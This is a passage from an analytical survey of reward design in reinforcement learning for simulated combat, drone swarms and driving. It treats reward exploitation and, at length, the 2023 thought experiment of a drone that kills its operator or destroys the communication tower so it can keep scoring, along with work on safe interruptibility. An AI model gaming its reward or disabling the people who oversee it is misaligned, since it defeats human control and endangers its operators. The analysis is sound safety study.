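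This is a sensible tactic and a clear improvement in casualties. But the comparison doesn't include how often either side reached the goal or how long it took. Experts had written the rules to follow doctrine, while the agent had trained specifically to avoid losses and destroy the enemy.

The agent's total reward is harder to interpret. It averaged 195 in training, but destroying 8.4 enemy units and losing 0.4 friendly ones accounts for only 8 points. The rest must have come mainly from damage to the enemy or from counting the same events more than once. Goecks and colleagues don't explain whether a damaged enemy unit earns 0.5 once, for every hit or at every step. If it earns 0.5 at every step, leaving it damaged but alive for more than two steps would earn more reward than destroying it, a loophole similar to letting shields recover in SMAC. The rise in enemy losses suggests that the agent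 did not rely heavily on such a loophole.

### The discount factor as a command decision

The TigerClaw reward specifies which events count, but the discount factor also affects how an agent fights. In 2020, Jonathan Boron and Christian Darken of the Naval Postgraduate School trained agents for small simulated attacks. Goecks and colleagues report that changing the discount factor led these agents to follow different principles of war, which are traditional rules of thumb for using military force. These principles include mass, which means concentrating strength at the decisive point, and economy of force, which means using no more strength than necessary on secondary tasks.

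In Cannon and Goericke's more detailed account of the result, three friendly units faced two enemy units, one weaker than the other. With a discount factor above 0.98, all three attacked the stronger enemy together and then moved on to the weaker one. Below 0.98, the agent tried to win as quickly as possible, with two units attacking the stronger enemy while the third attacked the weaker one alone.

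An invented example shows how such a threshold can arise. Suppose a massed attack earns 10 because it preserves more of the force, while a split attack earns 8 but finishes 11 steps sooner. If each plan receives its reward at the end, the two are equally good when

10γ¹¹ = 8

which gives a discount factor of about 0.98. At 0.99, the massed attack is worth 8.95 at the time the split attack would finish, so it is the better plan. At 0.97, it is worth only 7.15, and the agent should split its force. Moving from 0.99 to 0.97 changes the answer to a question that a commander would normally decide: how much of the force is it worth risking to finish sooner?

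*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that economists treat the discount factor as a person's preference between present and future rewards. In reinforcement learning, it also keeps the sum of an endless series of rewards finite and helps the calculations converge, so researchers often treat it as a setting to tune. An engineer who lowers it to make training more stable may also make the force favor immediate rewards over later ones.

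*Dynamic Operational Planning in Warfare* (2024) models a military campaign as a game and explicitly uses its discount factor to represent the preference for finishing before casualties and equipment losses mount. The discount factor stands in for losses because the model doesn't count them directly. TigerClaw has a separate penalty for losses, so a lower discount factor there would also make later losses count for less.

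Boron and Darken's result comes from a very simple battle on featureless ground against stationary defenders. Cannon and Goericke recreated the scenario in another simulator but did not test the massed attack, because two units could destroy an enemy there before a third joined in. The exact threshold of 0.98 therefore does not generalize.

The effect could still be large in TigerClaw, where battles lasted about 625 steps on average, according to training figures from Goecks and colleagues. With a discount factor of 0.99, a hypothetical bonus of 100 for seizing Lion at the end of the battle would add only about 0.2 to the return at the start, far less than the 10 points for getting a single platoon across the riverbed immediately. With a discount factor of 0.999, it would add about 54.

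## Trained task assignment for drone teams

The TigerClaw agent gave orders to individual units, so researchers could only infer from the units' movements how it had divided the work. In several simulated drone studies, the trained policy learns to divide the work directly. Planners with explicit weights also solve such problems, so each reward can be compared with the objective a planner would use.

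A trained system can keep the mission weights visible. In *Towards Efficient Low Altitude Sensing* (2026), the drones receive one reward at the end of each simulated mission:

r = ω₁ × (tasks completed on time) − ω₂ × (completion time) − ω₃ × (1 if the drones' communication network has split)

With ω₁ = 10 and ω₂ = 1, for instance, completing one more task on time would be worth prolonging the mission by up to ten units of time. A planner could maximize the same formula; the neural network only takes over the search for a good assignment. In other designs, neural networks take over much more.

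### Energy-aware drones with individual rewards

*Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (Li and Li, 2026) simulates drones that do jobs such as inspecting wind turbines. The drones start at a base on a 5 × 5 grid of points. Each task takes one to five steps of work at one point, and several drones can share it. There are always as many drones as tasks. In each step, a drone moves to a neighboring point, hovers, or works on the task at its location. Every drone has its own network, which receives the whole team's positions, remaining work and battery levels.

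A mission succeeds if the drones finish all tasks and each has enough energy left to return to base. A full battery holds 1,800 units. Flying uses 2.5 units per step, hovering 4, and working 7.

An earlier version, *Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Collaborative Execution in Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), gave every drone the same reward, based on the whole team's progress and batteries, and left open whether individual rewards would make the drones compete. In the 2026 version, each drone receives 1 for every step of work it completes itself. When the last task is finished, each drone also receives α times the fraction of its own battery that remains, or loses β instead if there is not enough energy to return. The printed formula applies this penalty to all drones if any of them cannot return, although Li and Li describe it as a penalty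 for the drone that ran out.

| What a planner would state | What replaces it in the trained system |
|---|---|
| Requirement: finish every task | Reward of 1 per step of work |
| Requirement: every drone can return | Penalty β |
| Goal: save energy | Coefficient α |
| Goal: finish early | Discount factor and a limit of 600 steps |
| Priorities among tasks | None, since every step of work counts the same |
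| Missions to prepare for | Randomly generated training missions |
| Assignment of drones to tasks | One network per drone |

Li and Li don't give values for α and β. The change in the second row is the most serious, because a planner would reject any plan that strands a drone, while β only reduces the reward for doing so. If β is greater than 1, a drone can even earn more by leaving the mission incomplete. Suppose a drone that can no longer get home is at the last unfinished step of work. Completing the step earns 1 − β, while hovering earns 0.

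This situation was probably rare, because the drones had plenty of energy. No two points on the grid are more than four moves apart. A planner that sent one drone to each task would finish any mission within nine steps, using less than 4% of each battery, but the study does not include a planner for comparison. In most tests, the trained networks succeeded in roughly 80% of missions or more. They still chose 15% of their actions at random when Li and Li compared the two rewards, which may explain some of the failures.

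On the 5 × 5 grid, success rates were similar with both rewards, but drones with individual rewards finished sooner. The difference grew when Li and Li enlarged the grid to 8 × 8 points and the team from 10 drones to 26. The success rate stayed close to 100% with individual rewards but fell sharply with the team reward, under which the average mission lasted almost until the time limit.

Li and Li attribute this to credit assignment, which is harder when 26 drones share one reward. Each drone's individual reward is based on what changed when that drone acted, much like a difference reward. Individual rewards also worked better than shared ones for the simulated Swiss fighter aircraft. However, Li and Li selected their training settings using the individual reward, which may have disadvantaged the team reward.

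The individual reward also changed the energy goal. The team reward counted the average battery level, which fell whenever any drone made a trip, while the individual reward counts only the drone's own battery. Suppose one drone is already working on a five-step task and another is three moves away. If the second drone joins, it arrives in time to do one step of work, and the task ends one step sooner. It receives a reward of 1 for this, even if a planner trying to save energy would have left it where it was.

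### Assigning pursuers to evaders

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Swarm Confrontation with High Uncertainty*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) use one network to assign each pursuer to an evader and other networks to steer the pursuers. In the simulation, 10 to 20 pursuers guard a point against an equal number of faster evaders. A pursuer captures an evader that comes within its capture radius of 0.6 to 1 m, and then neither can move. The pursuers win if they capture more than half of the evaders or keep them from the point until time runs out.

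Wu and colleagues start with a formula that a conventional optimizer could maximize directly. A pursuer with capture radius ρ at distance d from an evader has an estimated capture probability of

q = ρ / (ρ + d)

For each evader, the formula multiplies the evader's top speed by the probability that at least one of its assigned pursuers captures it. The effectiveness of the assignment is the sum of these products over all evaders.

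The network assigns the pursuers one after another. Each assignment earns a local reward, equal to the resulting increase in effectiveness. Once every pursuer has a target, there is also a global reward, the final effectiveness divided by the number of pursuers. Wu and colleagues combine the two with a weight ω₁:

r = ω₁ × local + (1 − ω₁) × global

The paper doesn't give a value for ω₁, but without discounting, ω₁ would not affect which assignment is best. The local rewards telescope, as in potential-based shaping, and add up to the final effectiveness, so both rewards rank complete assignments in the same order. With the paper's discount factor of 0.95, however, the tenth pursuer's contribution keeps only 63% of its value, so a large ω₁ favors assignments in which the first pursuers contribute the most.

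The speed factor can change the assignment more directly. Suppose two pursuers with a capture radius of 1 m are each 4 m from two evaders, one with a top speed of 1.0 m/s and the other 0.6 m/s. Each pursuer has a capture probability of 0.2. If they split up, the effectiveness is 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.32. If both pursue the faster evader, the probability of capturing it rises to 0.36, and so does the effectiveness. The formula gives a higher value to sending both after the faster evader, although splitting up would capture more evaders on average (0.40 instead of 0.36). The rules for winning count captured evaders, regardless of their speed.

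A commander could see this factor in a planner and change it, but in the trained system its effect also depends on other rewards. After initial training on the formula, the assignment network also receives a reward of 1 for each capture, plus the steering networks' rewards. These include a penalty at every step, equal to the distance to the assigned evader divided by the capture radius and multiplied by a second weight.

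That penalty can easily outweigh the formula. Suppose a pursuer with a radius of 1 m can chase the faster evader at 5 m or the slower one at 4 m. The effectiveness is 0.167 for the faster evader and 0.12 for the slower one, but the distance penalty, before weighting, is 5 per step for the faster and 4 for the slower. If the distances stay about the same, chasing the slower evader earns more reward unless the penalty's weight is below about 0.05. Wu and colleagues don't list this weight either. In ten-against-ten fights, the system's return averaged −1,177 even though it won 94% of them, so penalties must have made up most of the reward.

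The training scenario also assumed that all evaders follow the same rule, which draws them toward the guarded point and away from pursuers and obstacles. An additional group of networks estimates how uncertain the situation is and, when uncertainty is high, shortens the time until the next assignment. In a planner, the user could set that schedule directly.

In 100 simulated tests for each team size, the trained system won 94%, 90% and 87% of fights with 10, 15 and 20 agents on each side. The best competing method at each size won 86%, 83% and 80%. As Wu and colleagues describe them, none of the competing methods maximized the effectiveness formula directly, so the comparison doesn't show how much learning improved on doing so. The networks also worked in a small demonstration with real robots, in which three pursuers captured three evaders.

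In one simulated fight, pursuers with large capture radii surrounded an evader and left the capture to one with a smaller radius. Wu and colleagues describe this as sacrificing the less capable pursuer to preserve the others. The tactic is sensible because each pursuer can make only one capture. But the reward includes no penalty for using up a pursuer, so we can't infer from the tactic which losses a commander would accept.

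### Failures to look for in an allocation

The return can hide duplicated work. In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) built a simulated testbed in which agents choose tasks at different locations. If several agents pick the same task, the nearest one keeps it and the others lose a turn. They count contested tasks and lost turns separately. For example, five agents choosing the same task produce one contested task and four lost turns.

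They found that policies with nearly identical returns could coordinate in substantially different ways. Penalizing conflicts changed how the agents coordinated but had little effect on task return. They also warn that a low number of conflicts can mean that agents are inactive.

The reward can account for duplicated work. *Latent Semantic State Estimation for Reliable Swarming of UAVs under Intermittent Connectivity* (2026) does this for simulated reconnaissance drones, with separate weights for newly observed areas, redundancy and flying too close together. In Wu and colleagues' formula, a second pursuer adds less than the first, but they don't report how often pursuers chased the same evader unnecessarily. Li and Li don't count duplicated work either. In their simulation, the drones act one after another within each time step, so if two drones work on the last part of a task, the first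 earns 1 and the second uses energy for nothing.

Idle drones can be equally hard to detect. In Li and Li's four-task missions, one drone could do all the work using about 11% of its battery, and the mission would count as a success even if the other three never left the base. A long completion time would suggest idling, since one drone might need 36 steps for work that four could finish in nine, but Li and Li don't report how much each drone did. Cardei and colleagues measured idling caused by conflicts, but their agents could not choose to idle while tasks were available, so the testbed can't show whether they would have.

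A third failure is avoiding hard tasks. Li and Li give the same reward for a step of work near the base as for one far away, so discounting makes nearby tasks more attractive. Wu and colleagues' distance penalty similarly makes distant evaders less attractive. Neither study reports whether the agents neglected the harder tasks or targets.

Drones might also refuse work to save energy. Under Li and Li's individual reward, a step of work earns 1 and uses 7 of 1,800 battery units, which lowers the final bonus by about 0.004α. Ignoring travel and discounting, refusing work would therefore increase a drone's total reward only if α were greater than about 257. Such refusals seem unlikely with a moderate α, but Li and Li published no test for them. They infer better energy efficiency from shorter missions, although a mission can be short because more drones are flying.

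### Rewards that are themselves learned

Researchers can train a second network to produce the reward instead of choosing coefficients, as Abboud and Gal did with ARMS, their path-finding system. The agents move on a grid with obstacles. The simulator assigns each agent a goal and replaces it when the agent gets there, so the agents don't divide the tasks among themselves.

The original reward was 0.01 each time an agent stepped onto a point along its planned path. To make this reward sparse, Abboud and Gal withheld it for 20 steps and then paid the total. ARMS alternates between training the agents on the learned reward and improving that reward. In the second phase, it compares pairs of recorded 16-step segments and trains the reward network to rank them as the original reward does. If the network gives two segments totals of R₁ and R₂, the estimated probability that the first ranks higher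 is

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

With this learned reward, the agents collected far more of the original reward than agents trained without shaping, but they reached hardly any goals. Abboud and Gal attribute this to the cyclic behavior mentioned earlier, since an agent could earn the path reward about half the time by stepping back and forth.

The table shows results for one of the two training algorithms. Goals are team totals per 256-step episode, calculated from the published rates. The first two columns of results come from training with little exploration.

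| Agents | Original reward without shaping | Original reward with ARMS | Goals with ARMS, little exploration | Goals with ARMS, more exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,115 | 2,117 | 0.5 | 8.7 |
| 16 | 1,213 | 2,156 | 0.5 | 7.9 |
| 32 | 1,023 | 2,072 | 2.6 | 30.2 |

This is clear evidence of reward exploitation. Additional exploration helped, but each agent still reached about one goal or fewer per episode. The published goal counts cover only ARMS, so they don't show whether agents without shaping reached more or fewer goals.

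On 50 new maps, ARMS agents trained with more exploration also collided less. Teams of 32 agents had 4.3 collisions per step, compared with 7.8 without shaping. This suggests better coordination, but agents that make little progress may also have fewer chances to collide.

Abboud and Gal prove that a learned reward preserves the Nash equilibria if it ranks all possible courses of events exactly as the original reward does. This guarantee would not have prevented the back-and-forth movement, because the original reward already encouraged it. Their network is also unlikely to reproduce the ranking exactly, because it takes only one agent's surroundings and action as input and some of the segments it is trained on contain no reward.

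The proof also assumes that the outcome of every action is certain. When chance is involved, the size of each reward matters as well as the order. In the earlier game with a safe 9 and a gamble between 10 and −10, raising the 10 to 100 leaves the ranking unchanged, but the partners then need to match only 17% of the time, instead of 95%, for the gamble to be worthwhile. A learned reward could therefore rank outcomes the same way as the original and still lead to very different decisions about risk.

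*On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping* (Akella, 2025) tested a more decentralized design. Three simulated agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding. Each agent had its own reward network, which used only local information and added its output to the ordinary reward. These agents averaged a reward of −24.20, compared with −23.19 for independent agents without learned rewards, a difference that was not statistically significant. Agents trained with a central critic averaged 1.92.

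Akella blames the failure of the learned rewards on the instability of simultaneous learning, on credit assignment and on a mismatch between individual rewards and the team's goal. These problems are plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence that they set a fundamental limit, because it used one task, one reward network design and three training runs per method. ARMS also bases its learned reward on local information, and its agents earned more of the original reward even when they trained without a central critic. Unlike Akella's agents, though, ARMS agents shared one reward network, which learned from all their experience and used the original reward's ranking as a target.

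The agents with the central critic covered only 0.27 of the three landmarks on average, compared with 0.89 for those with learned rewards and 0.96 for the independent agents. Akella sees this as a conflict between local and team goals. In one passage, the paper reports that the learned rewards improved coverage by 7.5% over independent learning, but its own figures show a decrease of that size.

The averages may not measure success at the task. Distances and collisions can only reduce the reward, so an average of 1.92 must include bonuses from reward shaping. The printed formula adds up each agent's distance to its nearest landmark, so three agents close to the same landmark would receive almost no distance penalty, even if they left the other two landmarks uncovered. If the formula instead added up each landmark's distance to its nearest agent, every uncovered landmark would reduce the reward.

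### Group behavior that nobody rewarded

Unexpected behavior can arise without a faulty reward. In *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, Mi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained simulated predators and prey without rewarding them for forming groups. A predator received a reward of 1 for touching a prey, and the prey lost 1. The agents also received small penalties for accelerating and turning, and in enclosed areas for touching the walls. The prey still learned to herd together, fly in the same direction or swirl in circles.

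To find out why, Mi and colleagues placed a virtual prey, invisible to the others, at many positions and recorded how the policy would steer it. It headed for the lines where the two nearest predators are equally far away. Since all the prey headed for the same lines, they ended up close together. Prey retrained without information about their neighbors' direction of flight still formed groups, but prey retrained without information about relative positions did not.

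The prey's grouping appears to be a by-product of avoiding predators, which the reward was meant to encourage. In ARMS, by contrast, stepping back and forth earned reward without achieving the purpose of the task. The prey study measured where the prey gathered but not whether gathering helped them survive. Gathering could be harmful in another mission, since search drones that gathered along a line would leave most of the area unobserved.

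### How simulator fidelity affects crashes and rewards

Even with a fixed reward, the choice of simulator can change what drones learn. In *Calibrate Once, Fly Any Team*, Mednikov and Gal (2026) trained teams of 3 to 18 drones on four tasks, such as flying in a circle or taking up assigned positions. Every task penalized collisions. They used a simple simulator that treats drones as moving points and a detailed one based on measurements of real Crazyflie drones. They tested the finished policies only in the detailed simulator, not on physical drones.

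A real drone has to tilt before it changes direction, and the simple simulator leaves out part of this delay. Policies trained in it tend to overcorrect when the physics becomes more realistic. Mednikov and Gal therefore recorded single drones in the detailed simulator and trained a small network to correct the simple simulator. They then trained the teams in the corrected simulator.

These teams earned more reward than teams trained in the uncorrected simulator in all 24 combinations of task and team size, and more than teams trained from scratch in the detailed simulator in 22 of the 24. The strongest competitor, a policy trained in the simple simulator and then briefly in the detailed one, led the new method by about 22% with three drones but by less than 1% with 12 or more.

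Training in the more accurate simulator often produced worse policies, which Mednikov and Gal attribute to crashes. With 18 drones, training from scratch caused 60,000 to 100,000 crashes per run, and crashes occurred in 16% to 63% of steps, depending on the task. In one task, teams of nine or more became so cautious about collisions that they performed poorly. Frequent crashes during training gave the collision penalty more influence on the policy, even though the designers had not raised it.

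Mednikov and Gal report no training crashes for their own method, but they counted only crashes in the detailed simulator, where their drones flew one at a time to collect data. Collisions between drones in the simple simulator reduced the reward but did not count as crashes. For the finished policies, they report total reward but not the number of crashes, so a higher score could reflect more accurate flying, fewer collisions or both.

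## The 2023 story of a drone that attacked its operator

Researchers built and ran all the systems described so far, but nobody trained the drone in the most widely reported story of reward exploitation by a military aircraft. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told the story at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference held in London on May 23–24, 2023.

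Robinson and Bridgewater reported the talk for the society in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*. In their account, a drone in a simulated test had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator gave the final "go" or "no go". When the operator refused permission, the drone killed the operator because "it got its points by killing that threat". After the trainers took points away for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

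The story spread on the evening of June 1. Vice News, Insider and Fox News all ran headlines about a simulation, according to Channel 4's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, ‘Kills’ Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test*. Navy Times reports that Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek denied on June 2 that the service had conducted any such simulation and called the story a thought experiment.

The Royal Aeronautical Society added a correction to its report the same day. Hamilton said that he had misspoken, that the thought experiment came from outside the military, and that the Air Force had not tested any weaponized AI in this way, in reality or in simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) found no further details about who had devised the thought experiment. Tuquero's PolitiFact fact-check of June 5, *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct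 AI simulation in which military drone killed* (2023), rated as false the claim that the Air Force had run such a simulation.

The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was* raised the possibility that press officers at headquarters did not know about an obscure test at Eglin Air Force Base, where Hamilton commanded a group. Hamilton's correction largely resolves that doubt, because he said the Air Force had never run the experiment. He did not withdraw the idea behind the story, though, and said the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. That claim is about reward design and can be examined without a simulation.

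### What the training would have to contain

A learned policy could attack its operator without realizing that the operator was in its way, although Hamilton said the system "started realizing" this. Paul Scharre, who helped develop the Pentagon's policies on autonomous systems, commented on the story in DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled* (2023). He said that surprising behavior in reinforcement learning often comes from an agent that takes its directions literally or finds a hack in its reward, and rarely from one that understands its situation and turns on its controller. His example was a program that learned to pause Tetris just before the last brick fell, so that it would never lose.

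The Tetris program needed only a pause button among its possible actions. For a drone to learn the behavior in Hamilton's story, its training would have to meet several conditions:

- The simulator contains the operator, and for the second half of the story also the tower, as objects in the same world as the missile sites.
- The drone's actions can harm the operator or break the link, and the simulator works out what happens to later orders.
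- A refusal prevents the drone from firing, but silence does not.
- The drone explores enough to stumble on the attack and then destroys sites that the operator would have refused.
- The reward counts destroyed sites whether or not the operator approved them, and gives little or no weight to obedience.

The third condition for the story to work is that "no" is binding and silence means "yes". If the drone could ignore a refusal, a drone that earned points for every site would fire anyway, and attacking the operator would gain it nothing. If the drone needed an explicit "go" for each strike, it could not fire at all after losing its operator. A reader on the Boing Boing forum made this second point in *Even better might be to stop every solution to problems from defaulting*. Robinson and Bridgewater's phrase "final go/no go" suggests, however, that the drone had to wait for a "go".

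Some real air-defense systems have automatic modes in which they engage incoming missiles unless an operator intervenes. But these systems do not learn from rewards during use, and they cannot select the people supervising them as targets.

Exploration is a practical obstacle, because a drone must hit the operator's position by chance before training can reinforce doing so. Suppose an untrained drone does this in one simulated mission out of 10,000. The first TigerClaw agent trained on 8,000 battles. Over that many missions, the chance of at least one hit would be 55%, and a single hit would usually change the policy very little. Over 212,000 missions, the length of the OpSim training, the drone would hit the position about 21 times, and training might begin to reinforce the behavior.

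The simulated fighters, StarCraft armies and drone teams in the previous sections did not meet even the first condition, since none had a human operator who could refuse a strike. Designers would have to add an operator, for instance to teach a drone how to work with a human supervisor. Hamilton's outcome is plausible in a simulator with such an operator and a carelessly designed reward, but the story gives no evidence of how often anyone builds one.

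### Why a penalty can leave the incentive in place

The second half of the story, in which the trainers penalize one attack and the drone switches to another, is more useful to a designer. In an invented version, a mission has ten missile sites worth 10 points each, and the operator approves seven and refuses three. The drone can destroy every site it is free to fire at. Attacking the operator or the tower at the start of the mission takes no time, and rewards are not discounted. Silence counts as permission except in the fourth row.

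| Training rule | Drone accepts refusals | Drone attacks operator | Drone attacks tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points per site destroyed | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Same, with −10 for killing the operator | 70 | 90 | 100 |
| Same, with −50 for killing the operator | 70 | 50 | 100 |
| 10 points per site, but no firing without approval | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 points per approved site, nothing for others | 70 | 0 | 0 |
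| 10 points per permitted site, −10 per forbidden site | 70 | 40 | 40 |

Under the first rule, the operator's refusals deprive the drone of 30 points, so it gains 30 by preventing them. A penalty of 10, the amount TigerClaw's reward subtracted for any friendly unit, is too small to outweigh this gain. A penalty of 50 is large enough, but it applies only to killing the operator, so the drone can still gain the 30 points by silencing the operator in some other way.

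Adding a penalty of 50 for destroying the tower would fix this example, but in a richer simulator the designers would have to anticipate every event that could stop a refusal from arriving. That can be hard, as OpenAI found when its simulated hide-and-seek agents discovered new exploits after the researchers had blocked an earlier one.

The last three rules remove the 30-point gain. Under the first two, a drone without approvals either cannot fire or earns nothing for firing. Under the third, it loses points for each site it strikes that the operator would have refused. Designers can calculate this penalty in a simulator because they wrote the rule that the simulated operator follows. Under any of these rules, attacking the operator late in the mission, after the approved strikes, would not raise the return. Even a small penalty for harming the operator would then make the attack a net loss.

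These rules create new problems. A reward for approved sites gives the drone an incentive to obtain approval whether or not the operator is right to give it, so designers would need to check that the drone's reports to the operator are accurate. The last rule depends on how well the simulated operator represents a real one.

The War Zone asked why the imagined designers had penalized attacks on friendly forces instead of blocking them entirely. A block, like the flight limits on the X-62A, is stronger than a penalty. But a block that covers only the operator's position would still allow an attack on the tower, as the penalty in the third row does.

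### Authorization outside the learned policy

One reply to the story is that real weapons keep authorization separate from the learned policy. The policy may fly the aircraft and propose targets, but a separate mechanism releases the weapon only after a human approves. This corresponds to the fourth rule in the table. This separation prevents unapproved weapon releases whatever the policy has learned, as long as the mechanism works and the policy cannot alter it.

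Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that he didn't think the events could have happened as described. He said the review process under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons would have caught anything like it. Such a review is more likely to find a missing authorization step, which is visible in a system's design, than an incentive that a trained policy picked up from its reward.

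The separation also applies only to what the mechanism controls. A drone that carries missiles can still fly into something, and a one-way attack drone is itself the weapon, so its authorization would have to cover the flight path. An approval step does not determine which targets the policy proposes or how many aircraft it risks to reach them, so the operator can refuse a bad proposal but may never see a better one.

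Not every weapon has such an approval step. The US directive in force at the time required appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but not human approval of each strike. The War Zone described US policy as stricter, writing that it keeps a human in the loop for decisions about lethal force.

On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026) reports that investigators found no antenna in the wreckage and no link to an operator. The drone had been sent to strike a gas station. Its onboard software picked out propane tanks there, but the drone hit a wall and exploded. *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) says these could be the first reported civilian deaths in the war caused by a completely AI-driven system.

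Neither account mentions reinforcement learning, so the attack is not evidence of reward exploitation. It shows, however, that the reply does not apply to all drones now in use. People chose to launch this one, but without a link nobody could approve or refuse the final attack.

### Agents that are indifferent to interruption

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong had already studied a more general form of the problem in Hamilton's story. They asked how to train an agent that learns neither to prevent human interruptions nor to seek them. In their example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a human shuts it down and carries it in, so it gets no reward. Going outside therefore yields only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay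 indoors, although its owners consider the outdoor work more important.

Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat interruptions as external to the task. During an interruption, a substitute policy chooses the agent's actions. The agent should still learn the behavior that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. The robot would then continue to value a trip outside at 1 and have no reason to avoid the human.

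Whether an agent learns this way depends on the algorithm. Q-learning, a value-based method, does, because it estimates the value of the best next action even when an interruption forces a different one. Sarsa, a related method, learns from the actions the agent actually takes, so interruptions distort its estimates, but a small change fixes this. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether all methods that search for a policy directly could be fixed as easily. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) classes policy-gradient methods as not safely interruptible in their standard form, though a simple modification sometimes helps. PPO, one of the two algorithms in the Swiss group's 3D air combat study, is a policy-gradient method.

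The guarantee also requires the agent to keep exploring, so early in training an interruption cannot take effect every time the human presses the button. The probability that it does rises toward 1 as learning continues. This is acceptable in a simulator, but hardly in an armed drone that is still learning in flight.

Orseau and Armstrong note a simpler option for a policy that stops learning before deployment, which is to train it fully and add the interruption mechanism afterward. A drone that was never interrupted in training had no chance to learn that stopping the operator increases its reward. It would also have had no practice at continuing a mission after a refusal, and might do so badly.

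Indifference would not have corrected the reward in Hamilton's story. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have written a correct reward, but the drone earned points for sites that its operator did not want destroyed. An indifferent drone would have no incentive to attack the operator. It would also learn nothing from the refusals and would keep proposing the same three sites. Nor would it have any particular reason to protect the operator, for example if the tower stood close to a missile site.

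The problem becomes harder with several agents. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, even though it receives a small penalty for doing so.

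Bob's car learns from interruptions to Adam's, so giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm designed for one agent would not solve this. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore require that interruptions do not affect how agents update their estimates of each action's value. They show that agents can meet this requirement under certain conditions if they observe everyone's actions. Agents that observe only their own actions can fail even in very simple games, because they mistake a teammate's interrupted behavior for its normal behavior.

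El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that such agents can also meet the requirement if they discard the experiences affected by interruptions. In a drone swarm, each drone therefore needs a signal when an operator recalls another. A simulator can easily supply that signal during training, but drones that keep learning in the field would need a working communication link to receive it.

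## Calculating the risks and losses a reward accepts

Calculations like those for the invented mission with ten missile sites also show how much risk a published reward function accepts. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for self-driving cars that also applies to combat.

### An audit of rewards for self-driving cars

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them closely, partly by writing to the researchers. They estimated the return G of three drives. In the good one the car reaches its destination, in the bad one it crashes halfway, and in the safe one it stays parked. The indifference point is the probability p of a successful drive at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

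G(safe) = p × G(good) + (1 − p) × G(bad)

Solved for p, this gives

p = (G(safe) − G(bad)) / (G(good) − G(bad))

One reward function in the audit, for crossing an intersection, gave the car 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each 0.2-second step. If crossing takes four seconds, success earns 0.8 and a crash halfway earns −10.1. Waiting until the 20-second time limit earns −1. The indifference point is therefore a success probability of 9.1 / 10.9, or about 83%, so this reward favors driving even if almost one attempt in six ends in a crash.

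The time limit was 60 seconds in scenes where something blocked the car's view, and waiting would earn −3. If crossing still takes four seconds, the indifference point falls to 65%. The reward would then accept about twice the crash risk when the view is blocked.

To compare rewards with human drivers, Knox and colleagues converted the indifference points into kilometers per collision. At 83%, the car completes about 5.1 crossings for every crash, plus half a crossing before the crash. With a crossing of about 20 meters, that comes to 0.11 km per collision. The strictest reward, for driving through a crowd, had an indifference point of 96%, but its drives were only about 40 meters long, so it accepted a collision every 1.02 km. (The paper prints a return of −515.71 for the crash in this case, which would give 82%. The reward formula gives about −2,342, which matches the published 96%.)

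These were the two best results among the nine rewards for which the calculation was possible. The other seven give a car more points for crashing halfway than for staying parked. In the reward published with the driving simulator CARLA, each meter of progress earns 1 point, and the collision term subtracts only 0.00002 for total damage. A car that crashes halfway through a 1 km drive earns about 501 points, while a parked car earns 0. One of the seven rewards was for a racing video game, where a crash harms nobody.

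None of the nine rewards required a car to drive more safely than a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even the strictest would favor driving for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate for that teenager. Their estimate is roughly 2,000 km per collision for the drunk teenager and 75,000 km for a sober one, assuming that alcohol multiplies the risk by 37. The comparison is rough, because the human figures cover police-recorded collisions on ordinary roads, while the strictest reward was for very short drives among pedestrians.

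One objection to a large collision penalty is that it can teach a car never to move. While the car still drives badly, it earns more reward on average by staying parked, so it may never practice enough to improve. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can begin with a policy that already drives fairly well, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

### The other checks

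One of the audit's eight checks is for reward shaping that lacks a guarantee like that of potential-based shaping. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 publications. They examined eight of these closely and found that none separated the shaping from the true reward. One reward penalized changing lanes, which could make a car less likely to move away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

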